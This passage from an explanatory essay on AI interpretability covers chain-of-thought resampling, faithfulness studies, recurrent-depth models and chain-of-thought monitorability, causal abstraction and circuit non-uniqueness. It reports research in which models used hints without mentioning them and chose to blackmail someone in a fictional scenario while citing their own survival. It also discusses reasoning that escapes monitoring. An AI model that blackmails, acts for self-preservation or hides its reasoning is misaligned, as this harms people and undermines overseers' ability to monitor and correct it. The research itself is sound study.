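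A mathematics problem can have many wrong answers, so they compare whole distributions of answers and not just one percentage. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p′(a) ln [p′(a) / p(a)]

p(a) is the share of runs that reach answer a when the sentence is kept, and p′(a) is the share when it is replaced. If the sentence makes no difference, D is zero. In the invented example, D is 0.55 ln(0.55/0.90) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.10), or about 0.41.

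The main experiments used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. Bogdan and colleagues ran it ten times on each of 1,000 mathematics problems and selected ten that it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. For each problem, they analysed one correct and one incorrect chain of thought. These 20 texts averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. At 100 runs per sentence, a text of that length would require about 14,400 continuations, but the researchers left out sentences that came after the model had settled on an answer.

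Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or went back on an earlier step had the largest effects. Calculations had smaller effects, though they made up about a third of all sentences. In an older method, researchers interrupt the model after each sentence and force it to answer at once. Calculations then seem to matter most, because the forced answer improves once the model has written down a result. But an earlier decision may already have made the calculation almost inevitable.

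In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four bits, which makes 20. This is wrong because the first 6 is 0110 in four bits, and its leading zero doesn't count. As the model continued with this approach, its chance of reaching the right answer fell. The chance rose sharply at the thirteenth sentence, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal. The conversion gave 419,430, which takes 19 bits. The model noticed the conflict with 20, checked its arithmetic and eventually identified the leading zero as the cause.

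Forcing an answer at the thirteenth sentence would have missed that sentence's importance, because the model had not yet converted anything. Resampling can instead miss the importance of the calculation that follows. Once the model had decided to convert the number, it would probably have worked out 419,430 in almost every run, so that step would get a low score even though the answer depended on it. Resampling is therefore good at explaining why a run ended in 19 and not 20, but less good at identifying the steps that produced the answer.

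The researchers also looked inside the model for the same structure. Some attention heads concentrated on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. In another test, the researchers blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the probabilities of later tokens changed. The results correlated with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 texts, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial because the two methods measure partly different things. This evidence supports the idea that some sentences guide the rest, but it is far from identifying a circuit that explains how.

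A sentence can also score low because the model can reach the same answer another way. If the model would have written the same idea later, removing it once changes little. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore remove an idea each time it reappears, until the model stops writing it. They count the removals and then measure the effect on the outcome.

They also found that the source of a replacement sentence matters. When they inserted handwritten sentences to discourage a model from blackmailing someone in a fictional scenario, the rate of blackmail hardly changed, and the model often ignored the sentences or quickly went back on them. Sentences expressing the same doubts had much larger effects when the model itself had produced them at that point, and sometimes eliminated the blackmail. Researchers who edit a chain of thought by hand and see no change may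 therefore underestimate how much the text matters.

### Causing an answer and describing its causes

A sentence in a model's written reasoning can influence its answer without accurately explaining why the model gave it. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what actually caused the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested faithfulness by giving language models example questions whose correct answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A on a new question, and their written reasoning supported that choice without mentioning the pattern.

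Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models in 2025. They planted a hint about the answer in the prompt, selected cases in which the model had evidently used the hint, and checked whether its chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent, according to NDTV's *AI Models Hiding What They Think From Users?* The same article quotes Anthropic's conclusion that advanced reasoning models very often hide their true thought processes. But the omission of the hint doesn't establish that the model had the true explanation available and held it back, as "hide" implies.

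Macar and colleagues studied how a hint affects a model's answer when the chain of thought doesn't mention the hint. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions, with and without a line saying that a professor favoured a particular wrong option. In 40 questions, the line raised the chance that the model chose that option by at least 10 percentage points. For each of these questions, they picked one chain of thought that ended in the professor's option and never mentioned the professor.

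They then pasted the beginning of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint and had the model finish it 100 times. The more text they pasted, the more often the model chose the professor's option. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. So the hint worked at least partly through the text, by influencing which facts the model recalled and whether it reconsidered. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30 per cent less often when the model had seen a hint. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. The experiment shows how a hint can influence reasoning, but it doesn't measure how often this happens, because they chose only cases in which the hint worked and the model didn't mention it.

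This helps explain how a chain of thought can be part of the mechanism and still mislead its reader. Each pasted sentence contributed to the answer, but someone who read them all would not have learned about the professor. The same pattern appeared when Macar and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-8B, decide whether to interview candidates whose CVs were identical except for names that suggested a different gender or ethnicity. Sentences in the chain of thought that called a candidate overqualified made a rejection more likely. The name could change how often such sentences appeared, but the chain of thought never gave the name as a reason.

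A model can also state a reason that has little influence on what it does. In the blackmail scenario, models sometimes wrote that their own survival mattered more than ethics. Across four models, such sentences stopped reappearing after one to four removals, and removing them changed the probabilities of the outcomes only slightly, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. A change in the probability of one of two outcomes from 50 to 53 per cent gives a divergence of 0.002. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

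Macar and colleagues suggest that the sentences about survival are rationalisations more than causes, and that their finding casts doubt on self-preservation as the motive. The first conclusion is better supported than the second. If the model has an internal state that favours survival, removing every sentence about survival doesn't remove that state. It could affect the plan directly, as the professor's opinion did, without appearing in the text.

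### Is it right to call this text thinking?

Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues have argued that researchers should stop describing these intermediate tokens as reasoning or thinking. *On Anthropomorphizing Token Traces*, an essay that largely agrees, explains why. People are often wrong about why they did something and invent a plausible reason afterwards, so a model that learns from human explanations may learn how people talk about reasoning rather than how to reason. A readable chain of thought may also be a poor guide to what makes a model good at its task. When DeepSeek trained a model to write in a more consistent language, its performance got slightly worse. Kambhampati and colleagues think chains of thought probably improve answers mainly because extra tokens give the model more computation, in which case the words might hardly matter.

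Resampling provides some evidence against that last suggestion. If only the amount of computation mattered, replacing a sentence with one that means something different should rarely change the distribution of answers. In the 66666 problem, the decision to convert the number to decimal changed it a lot. The comparison is imperfect because a different sentence can also make the text that follows longer or shorter, but it is difficult to see how length alone would produce the switch from 20 to 19.

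The comparison with unreliable human explanations applies more clearly to a model's reports of how it reached an answer than to the working it writes out beforehand. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it had carried a 1 to add 36 and 59 came after its answer, so it could not have affected that answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it. Similarly, a person who is a poor judge of their own motives can still depend on the remainders they write down in long division.

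Kambhampati and colleagues are nevertheless right that a reader cannot infer from a convincing text that the model has stated its motives or used the words in their ordinary sense. Calling the text "thinking" is harmless if the word refers to steps that help produce an answer, but misleading if it implies that the text records everything that led to the answer.

### Following the path of internal states

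Sentences are only one way to divide up a long computation. Researchers can also treat a network's activations as a point in a space and describe how the point moves, as supporters of the dynamical hypothesis would recommend. In 2013, David Sussillo and Omri Barak showed how to do this for recurrent networks, which feed their own state back into themselves at every step. Such a network obeys a rule of the form

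x′ = F(x, u)

where x is its state, x′ is the rate at which that state changes, and u is the input. A fixed point is a state at which F is zero, so the network stays there if nothing disturbs it. Sussillo and Barak searched for fixed points by having a computer minimise

q(x) = ½ ‖F(x, u)‖²

which is half the squared speed of the state. They then worked out how the network moves near each point.

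One of their networks had to store the sign of the latest pulse on each of three inputs. Three signs allow eight combinations, and the network developed eight stable fixed points, arranged like the corners of a cube. Other fixed points between them resembled mountain passes, stable in some directions and unstable in others. A new pulse pushed the state over a pass and into the region around another corner.

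This account keeps the idea of representation and describes how representations change. Each corner carries information about three past pulses, and the output depends on that information. A burst of noise could push the network to the wrong corner, and its output would then indicate a pulse that never came. Another of their networks produced waves at a frequency set by its input. Its state circled an unstable fixed point, and the analysis explained its speed. The idea of representation adds much less here, because a point on the circle need not stand for anything beyond the wave's current stage.

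Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, can follow a path too. Suppose a stranger has a fair coin and a biased one that lands heads nine times in ten, and secretly swaps them before one toss in ten. An observer who starts with even odds and sees heads should put the chance of the biased coin at 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25), or about 64 per cent. A possible swap reduces this to about 61 per cent for the next toss. The general rule is

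b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) p(x, j | i) / p(x)

where b(i) is the observer's probability that the source is in hidden state i, and p(x, j | i) is the chance that a source in state i produces the symbol x and moves to state j. The total chance of seeing x is p(x), and b′ is the updated belief.

An observer's belief about which hidden state the source is in can be plotted as a point, on a line if there are two states and in a triangle if there are three. For some three-state sources, the beliefs an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict symbols from such a source and reported in 2024 that a linear readout of the residual stream reproduced the fractal. The networks' activations tracked beliefs about the hidden source, although training had rewarded them only for predicting the next symbol.

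Here the process account already includes representations, because the moving point is a belief about something. Like any probe, though, the readout doesn't show that the network uses these beliefs. The rule also describes the sequence of beliefs without explaining how the transformer computes them. In a transformer, the last layer's output at one position can't feed into the lower layers at the next, so the network can't simply update its latest belief as the rule does. A mechanistic explanation would have to show how attention gathers the evidence from earlier positions instead.

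Some newer models do feed their internal state back. The Decoder's *Huginn* describes a language model that Jonas Geiping and colleagues introduced in 2025, which repeats a central block of layers before it writes each token. Put simply, the state s after round i is

s(i) = R(e, s(i−1))

where e is the processed input and R is the repeated block, whose weights are the same in every round. In training, the number of rounds varied at random between 1 and 64, and was usually low. The model did better on mathematics tests than several open models with twice as many parameters, and its designers hoped it could carry out kinds of reasoning that are hard to put into words.

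When the model worked on mathematical problems, its state sometimes moved in circles. The researchers took these paths as evidence that the model had learned to use its internal space in new ways, but the movement could be either a count or a by-product of the repetition. A block that turns part of the state by 90 degrees in each round returns that part to its starting point after four rounds, whatever the state stands for. Researchers could test for a count by turning the state a quarter of the way round and checking whether the answer changes as it would if the model had miscounted. Without such a test, the path describes what the model does between input and output but doesn't show whether its states represent anything.

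Each round of a loop in a language model affects only later rounds, so anyone can redraw the loop as a longer stack of layers that share their weights. The loop therefore doesn't make the model more like the Watt governor.

### Reasoning that the model does not write down

These loops became a practical concern when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra around the start of September 2026. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that safety researchers thought Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had co-written a 2025 paper that asked developers to measure and report how well people can monitor a model's reasoning. *Caution*, an opinion piece published in Mint the same month, noted that Astra reportedly uses this kind of looping, called "recurrent depth", and that OpenAI said it had become less able to monitor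 the model.

How much reasoning can be hidden in a loop depends on how long the loop runs. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes a four-layer model that goes through layers 2 and 3 three times. The input passes through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, which is eight steps in a row, as many as an ordinary eight-layer model could do without writing anything. Pachocki defended Astra on these grounds, saying that the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. On that account, Astra is closer to a somewhat deeper ordinary model than to one that works out a whole problem without writing anything down.

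Companies have reasons to keep the loops short. Every extra round adds computation to each token, so a model with a fixed compute budget can write fewer tokens. Astral Codex Ten adds that models learn to reason in words from human text, but have no comparable examples of reasoning in activations. However, a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, whereas the residual stream at one position contains thousands of numbers. If training methods improve, companies will still have an incentive to avoid that limit.

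Unwritten reasoning can increase without any loops. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(tₖ))

where p(tₖ) is the probability the model gave to the k-th of N tokens. If it always gives the correct token a one in four chance, its perplexity is 4. In November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reported with a large team at OpenAI that models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. Further training by trial and reward, and training on text from other models, can also make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. The team described both abilities as imperfect stand-ins for how hard a model is to monitor, but expected monitoring to become harder as models improve.

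*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post from 5 December 2026, collects evidence for the same link. It finds a strong correlation between a model's perplexity before its final training and what the finished model can do without written reasoning. Newer models tend to differ from older ones in many ways at once, so the correlation alone can't show how much of the change comes from perplexity. But it does suggest that a developer could build a less readable model without intending to.

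This trend would affect resampling too. If a model settles on its answer in the first pass, it will give that answer in nearly all of 100 runs, whichever sentence the researchers replace, and every sentence will get a score near zero. Such scores could be a sign that the text isn't producing the answer, especially if the model also answers correctly without any text. To find out what is producing it, researchers would have to go back to the activations.

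Tools that read a model's internal activity can sometimes recover a calculation the model doesn't write down. Banyan Hill's *Researchers Just Unlocked AI's Black Box* recounts an experiment in which Claude had to copy out a sentence while working out 3² − 2. Claude wrote only the sentence, but the Jacobian lens detected the idea of arithmetic, then nine, then seven. Looping may complicate such readings, because a layer that runs several times may do a different job each time, and the lens's single average for that layer might not describe any of those jobs well.

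## Is there one correct mechanism behind a given behaviour?

Suppose a stair light has two switches, A upstairs and B downstairs, and a chip turns the light on when exactly one of them is up. Logicians call this function "exclusive or" (XOR). The chip could compute it in at least two ways. It could check whether at least one switch is up and whether both are, then turn the light on if the first is true and the second is false. Or it could check whether only A is up and whether only B is up, then turn the light on if either is true.

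| A | B | Design 1: at least one | Design 1: both | Design 2: only A | Design 2: only B | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An engineer who can reach the chip's two internal wires can tell these designs apart, which nobody could do just by flicking the switches. The engineer puts only B up and notes the value on the first wire, then puts only A up, so that the light is on, and forces the noted value onto the first wire. In design 1 the wire carries "at least one", which is 1 in both situations, so the light stays on. In design 2 it carries "only A", which was 0 when only B was up, so the light goes out.

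*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with two small, noisy networks, one with loops and one without, whose outputs follow exactly the same probabilities at a chosen delay. Trials that only set the input and read the output could not distinguish them, however many were run. Recording a single internal unit would on average give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct network after about 17 trials.

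Unlike the engineer, who knew where the wires were and what they might carry, someone studying a trained network has to discover both, and more than one explanation may pass the test.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition wraps round as hours do: three hours after ten o'clock, it is one o'clock. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer trained on such sums placed the numbers around a circle and added their angles. On a clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Together they make 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, where the 1 is. The network's score for a possible answer c to the sum a + b followed

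score = cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle between one number and the next. The right answer gets the highest score, 1.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add the numbers from 0 to 58 and found that some of them used the circle differently. These networks took the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, that point lies on a line through the centre of the clock that runs from 15° to 195°. Doubling either angle gives the direction of 30°, so the answer is again 1. Zhong and colleagues called this the pizza algorithm, because such lines cut the clock face into slices, and called the earlier one the clock algorithm. The pizza score has an extra factor:

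score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

If the clock has a radius of 1, this factor is the halfway point's distance from the centre. It is 0.97 for 0 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, so a network that uses the pizza algorithm should be less confident about the second sum, although both equal 1 on the clock. For numbers directly opposite each other, the factor is 0. The halfway points for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are both at the centre of the clock, although the two sums have different answers.

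This difference allowed Zhong and colleagues to test which algorithm a network used. They scored networks from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning that confidence in the right answer depended less on the distance between the two numbers. A standard transformer scored 0.85. One whose attention they had held constant scored 0.17, as expected if it used the pizza algorithm. When they isolated one of the second network's circles, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in its output scores and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. The networks probably differed because the clock algorithm adds angles, which requires multiplication that attention can supply, whereas the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can compute. The pizza network made up for its weak spots by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. It got 32.8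 per cent of the sums right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

Two later papers dispute this apparently clear case of one behaviour with two mechanisms. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. On a clock, for example, 10 + 3 is 1 o'clock, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 or by 4, and 1 is the only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders. Because 59 is prime, it has no exact groups of numbers that share a remainder, so the networks use approximate ones. In one pizza network, neurons that responded strongly to a number also responded strongly to the numbers four above and four below it. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken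 and colleagues (2025) studied all the neurons behind each representation together. After comparing hundreds of circuits, they concluded that both kinds of network implement the same algorithm with geometrically equivalent representations.

The difference in confidence that Zhong and colleagues measured remains under either conclusion. Explaining why a network has low confidence on certain sums requires the more detailed description, while the more abstract one captures what the networks have in common. So the number of mechanisms here depends partly on the level of description. But two accounts can also conflict at the same level, and choosing between them then requires a more exact test.

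### Matching an algorithm to a network

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the network have the same effects as corresponding interventions on the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the low-level system, such as the landing-light chip with its voltages, and H is the algorithm. The intervention i changes L, and ω translates it into an intervention on H. "Run" computes the resulting values, and τ translates those in L into values in H. For the chip, τ maps 5 volts to 1 and 0 volts to 0, and ω might turn "force the first wire to 5 volts" into "set 'at least one' to 1". The condition holds if intervening on the chip and then translating the result gives the same values as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm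 with it.

Setting an internal value arbitrarily could put a network into a state that no input would produce. Researchers therefore mostly use interchange interventions, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines formally. They run the network on one input, the donor, and record an internal value. Then they run it on another input, the base, and replace the corresponding value with the donor's. The engineer did this to the chip, with "only B up" as the donor and "only A up" as the base.

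Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of pairs of base and donor inputs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. The light has four possible inputs, which make 16 pairs. Suppose the chip follows design 2, but a researcher believes its first wire carries "at least one". The outputs then match for 10 of the 16 pairs, or 62.5 per cent, whereas the correct hypothesis scores 100 per cent. The wrong hypothesis scores above 50 per cent partly because the light can only be on or off.

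*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory does not specify which interventions to test, and the choice can matter a great deal. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), a study of language models, found that switching off a set of neurons led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their activity with activity from other inputs. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where in the network each variable is. Researchers therefore usually require each variable to have a separate part of the network.

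Training often spreads a variable over many neurons, though, so researchers first need to describe the activations differently. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that learned to decide whether two pairs of objects both matched or both differed. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. No set of neurons corresponded to those intermediate checks. But when researchers rotated the axes used to measure the activations, swapped values along the new axes and rotated back, the network behaved as the algorithm predicted. A translation like this rotation is called an alignment map.

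### Counting the explanations that pass

An attribution graph that holds up under intervention has passed a test of this general kind, but another explanation might have passed too. Nobody can check every possible circuit in a large network, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and learned XOR, the landing-light function.

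In the first search, they deleted every combination of parts and kept the 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate whose output fitted the neuron's activity, and found an average of 535.8 complete readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all. In the second search, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each algorithm's steps might be. Both algorithms passed every interchange intervention, in a total of 159 placements.

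The 159 placements are more worrying than the logic-gate readings, because only the placements had to pass interventions. The readings only had to be consistent with the activations, and some of their variety comes from the labels that the method allows. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit from another XOR network. In twelve of them, the first neuron means "not both" and the second means "neither", and in the other twelve the meanings are swapped. The thresholds they report show that each neuron has three levels of activity, depending on whether none, one or both of the inputs are 1. The neuron means "not both" if a researcher draws the line between 0 and 1 below the middle level, and "neither" if the line is above it. If the method let researchers say that the neuron shows how many inputs are 1, they would not need to choose between these labels.

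Still, the 159 placements are a problem for anyone who expects the tests to identify one mechanism, and the problem grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one valid placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, at least up to four gates, which suggests that fewer alternative explanations fit a network that has to perform more tasks. They still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

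Evidence from language models is mixed. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits that share few connections can reproduce the same behaviour. There are so many possible circuits that some will produce nearly the same output, and small differences in output do not change the model's answer if its top choice is far enough ahead of the alternatives. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of particular groups of neurons in three model families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

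### Matching a network that has learned nothing

Méloux and colleagues tried only certain kinds of mapping. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mappings are unrestricted, then under certain assumptions any network that solves a task can be mapped onto any algorithm for that task, with perfect accuracy on interchange interventions.

The landing light shows what makes this possible. In design 2, both internal wires carry 0 when neither switch is up and also when both are. The wires therefore don't contain enough information to recover "at least one", so no mapping can find design 1 there. But if every input produced slightly different voltages, a sufficiently complicated mapping could identify the input from the voltages and assign the values design 1 would have. A swap might then require a combination that no input produces, such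 as "both" without "at least one". The mapping could assign this combination to any unused voltages that lead to the required output.

The proof assumes that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and that, for each output, every layer has some activation that can produce it. It also assumes that the possible inputs could in principle be listed, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that the network solves the task. Sutter and colleagues argue that real language models come close to meeting these conditions.

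Their experiments show that a computer can learn such mappings in practice. They first tested a small three-layer network on comparing two pairs. With rotations, the match with the expected algorithms was much worse in the third layer, which seemed to indicate where the network kept its intermediate results. With a more flexible mapping, itself a small neural network, two of the three algorithms they tried matched almost perfectly in every layer. The third stayed at about 50 per cent, which they attribute to the mapping still not being powerful enough. On an untrained network with random weights, the most flexible mapping reached over 80 per cent, compared with about 50 for guessing.

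A further experiment used Pythia, a family of open language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm used one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appeared. A flexible mapping matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The untrained models cannot do the task, so the proof does not cover them, and the ability to pick the right name must have come from the mapping.

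### Rocks, walls and programs

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem in 1988, when he argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a fixed number of states. John Searle claimed in 1990 that, under the right interpretation, his wall could count as running the word processor WordStar. If they were right, saying that a brain or a network runs a particular program would explain nothing.

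Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's construction, which can be illustrated with a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock's surroundings keep affecting it, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. We can call its states in the seven successive minutes s1 to s7. To match the rock to a machine that alternates between two states, A and B, we can let A stand for "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B for "s2, s4 or s6". The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the machine does.

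Chalmers replied that implementing a program also depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. If the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that is neither A nor B. And if the program has states it didn't enter that day, nothing in the rock corresponds to them. For the same reason, a chip wired to keep the landing light on does not compute XOR, even if its output is right all evening because nobody touches the switches.

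Chalmers then tried to rescue Putnam's argument and found that this reply was not enough. An object that contains a clock and a dial with enough settings implements every automaton without inputs, even by the stricter definition. Adding inputs does not fully solve the problem. If a machine that always outputs 0 is given a dial and a device that records every input, then by the definition it also implements a program that checks whether each input is prime and outputs 0 either way. Chalmers therefore required a program's states to have parts that can vary independently, each in a separate physical region. A system could still meet this requirement trivially if every part recorded the state of all the others, but with three parts the records would triple in length at each step. After 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start, which is impossible for any real object.

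Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answered with a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited period every such object at least implements the trace of a program's run. The trace is the sequence of states the program actually goes through during that run. This weaker claim may matter to a theory of which objects have minds, but a trace of one run doesn't explain behaviour in general.

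Interchange interventions meet Chalmers's first demand, since they test what a network would do in other circumstances. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard Sutter and colleagues' theorem as an even stronger argument of Putnam's kind. The theorem's mappings pass the tests that the rock fails, but they don't meet the requirement of separate regions, because they can mix all the neurons in a layer. Chalmers had warned that the requirement of independent parts would be too easy to meet if arbitrary mappings of the whole system could define those parts. But requiring strictly separate regions would also exclude the network that compares pairs, whose steps appeared only after a rotation. Chalmers suspected that the requirement was too strict, since an ordinary computer may move a value around its memory while a program runs.

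### What would narrow the choice?

Allowing only simple mappings, such as rotations, would exclude the most far-fetched matches. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the best rotation became more accurate roughly as the model learned the task, while a flexible mapping was almost perfectly accurate from the start of training. This suggests that the rotation is more informative, but they acknowledge that they cannot formally justify that intuition. The restriction also assumes something about how networks store variables, which is what researchers want to find out. Some small recurrent networks store a sequence by giving each position a different order of magnitude, and no rotation would separate the positions. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a pretrained language model.

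Simple mappings can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear mappings, which include rotations, can combine causally unrelated features so that they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone missed meaningful representations in harder tasks, but allowing a wider range of linear mappings made false matches more likely.

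Preferring the simplest account is another option, but it may be arbitrary. In Méloux and colleagues' networks, simplicity did not single out one explanation, and they ask whether anyone should dismiss an entirely different account because it has one more node. A study by He and colleagues had a more encouraging result. They tested five models with the same design as GPT-2, differing only in the random seed used in training, on sentences like the one about Kristi. In each model, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of attention heads carried the answer reliably enough, whereas GPT-2 itself needed three heads. However, this result depended on the threshold chosen for reliability. At a stricter threshold, some of the five models needed three heads, and in one model the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training while its accuracy hardly changed.

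A better test is whether an explanation predicts what the network will do with inputs that weren't used to find it. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible mapping on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with a different set. Geiger and colleagues recommend this kind of test and compare it to testing a child who can tell whether two pairs of shapes or faces show the same relation. If the child really compares the pairs, the skill should carry over to arrows that point up or down. They cite a study in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict how language models would handle new versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

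It is hard to decide which new inputs an explanation should cover. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of four tasks in three models. A circuit found on one variant often failed on the other. The first circuit may still be right for its own variant, since the model may use different mechanisms for sentences that people would class as the same task. Testing on new inputs can therefore narrow the range of an explanation without refuting it. Two explanations may also agree on every new input anyone has tried.

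Sometimes it is right to accept several explanations. Chalmers points out that one computer can run several programs at once, and that the same brain process may have several correct descriptions at different levels of detail. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) mentions research on Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, in which several circuits contributed the same answer in parallel, so an account of one circuit can be true but incomplete. Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic view, on which an explanation only has to help predict or control the network. Physicists already use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that describe different basic quantities but give the same predictions.

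This tolerance has limits. The XOR neuron cannot mean only "neither" and also mean only "not both", and someone who accepts both readings because each is useful is no longer asking what the neuron represents. But many practical claims do not require a unique mechanism. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues tested claims such as "some set of at most three heads carries the answer". They worked out in advance how many interventions each claim should need, and certified 220 of 223 claims. Such a claim remains true even if another set of heads could also carry the answer. However, an auditor who wants to know that a hiring model ignores an applicant's gender needs evidence about every route by which gender could affect the decision. Finding one circuit that works without using gender would not be enough.

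## If every part were known, would the behaviour be explained?

An auditor who has every weight in a hiring model and a record of every activation may still not know why the model rejected an applicant. Neuroscientists have never had such complete data about a brain, and many hope that understanding will follow once they do. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested that hope on a computer chip. They could compare their results with the right answer because engineers already understood the chip.

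### A chip treated as a brain

The chip was the MOS 6502. It and a nearly identical version, the 6507, ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an early Atari games console. Another team had dissolved the chip's casing in hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. A simulation based on this wiring can run old video games and gives the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, which comes to about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording chose Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play, so in practice the behaviour was the machine starting up a game.

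Neuroscientists often infer what a brain region does from what an animal can no longer do when that region is damaged. Jonas and Kording damaged the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, and checked whether the machine still drew the first frame of each game.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

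(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.) No transistor on the chip is specialised for Donkey Kong, although the usual reasoning would count some of the 186 as "Donkey Kong transistors". The chip's transistors belong to simple devices such as adders, which any program may use, and the results are little help in predicting which transistors a fourth game would need. Forcing a transistor on also differs from removing it, because a transistor that is stuck on may hold a shared wire at the wrong voltage and so stop a game to which it normally contributes nothing.

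The other methods had similar problems. Jonas and Kording counted each transistor's switch from off to on as a nerve impulse, and found a few transistors whose activity depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn. None of the five they show was directly involved in setting the brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms that looked like brain waves but were by-products of the computation. They also tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict later activity in another. The test correctly indicated that the chip's registers, which hold numbers it is working on, affect its accumulator, which holds results. In Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

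"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reduced the activity of all the transistors in a chip to six patterns over time. Some patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. Those signals matter to how the chip works, but someone who had found them would still not know what the chip does with the numbers it reads.

None of the methods that Jonas and Kording tried recovered the known explanation of how the chip works, a hierarchy that electrical engineering students learn. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (for example, by adding the numbers in two registers) and fetches the next one. The part that does arithmetic contains adders, the adders contain logic gates, and the gates contain transistors.

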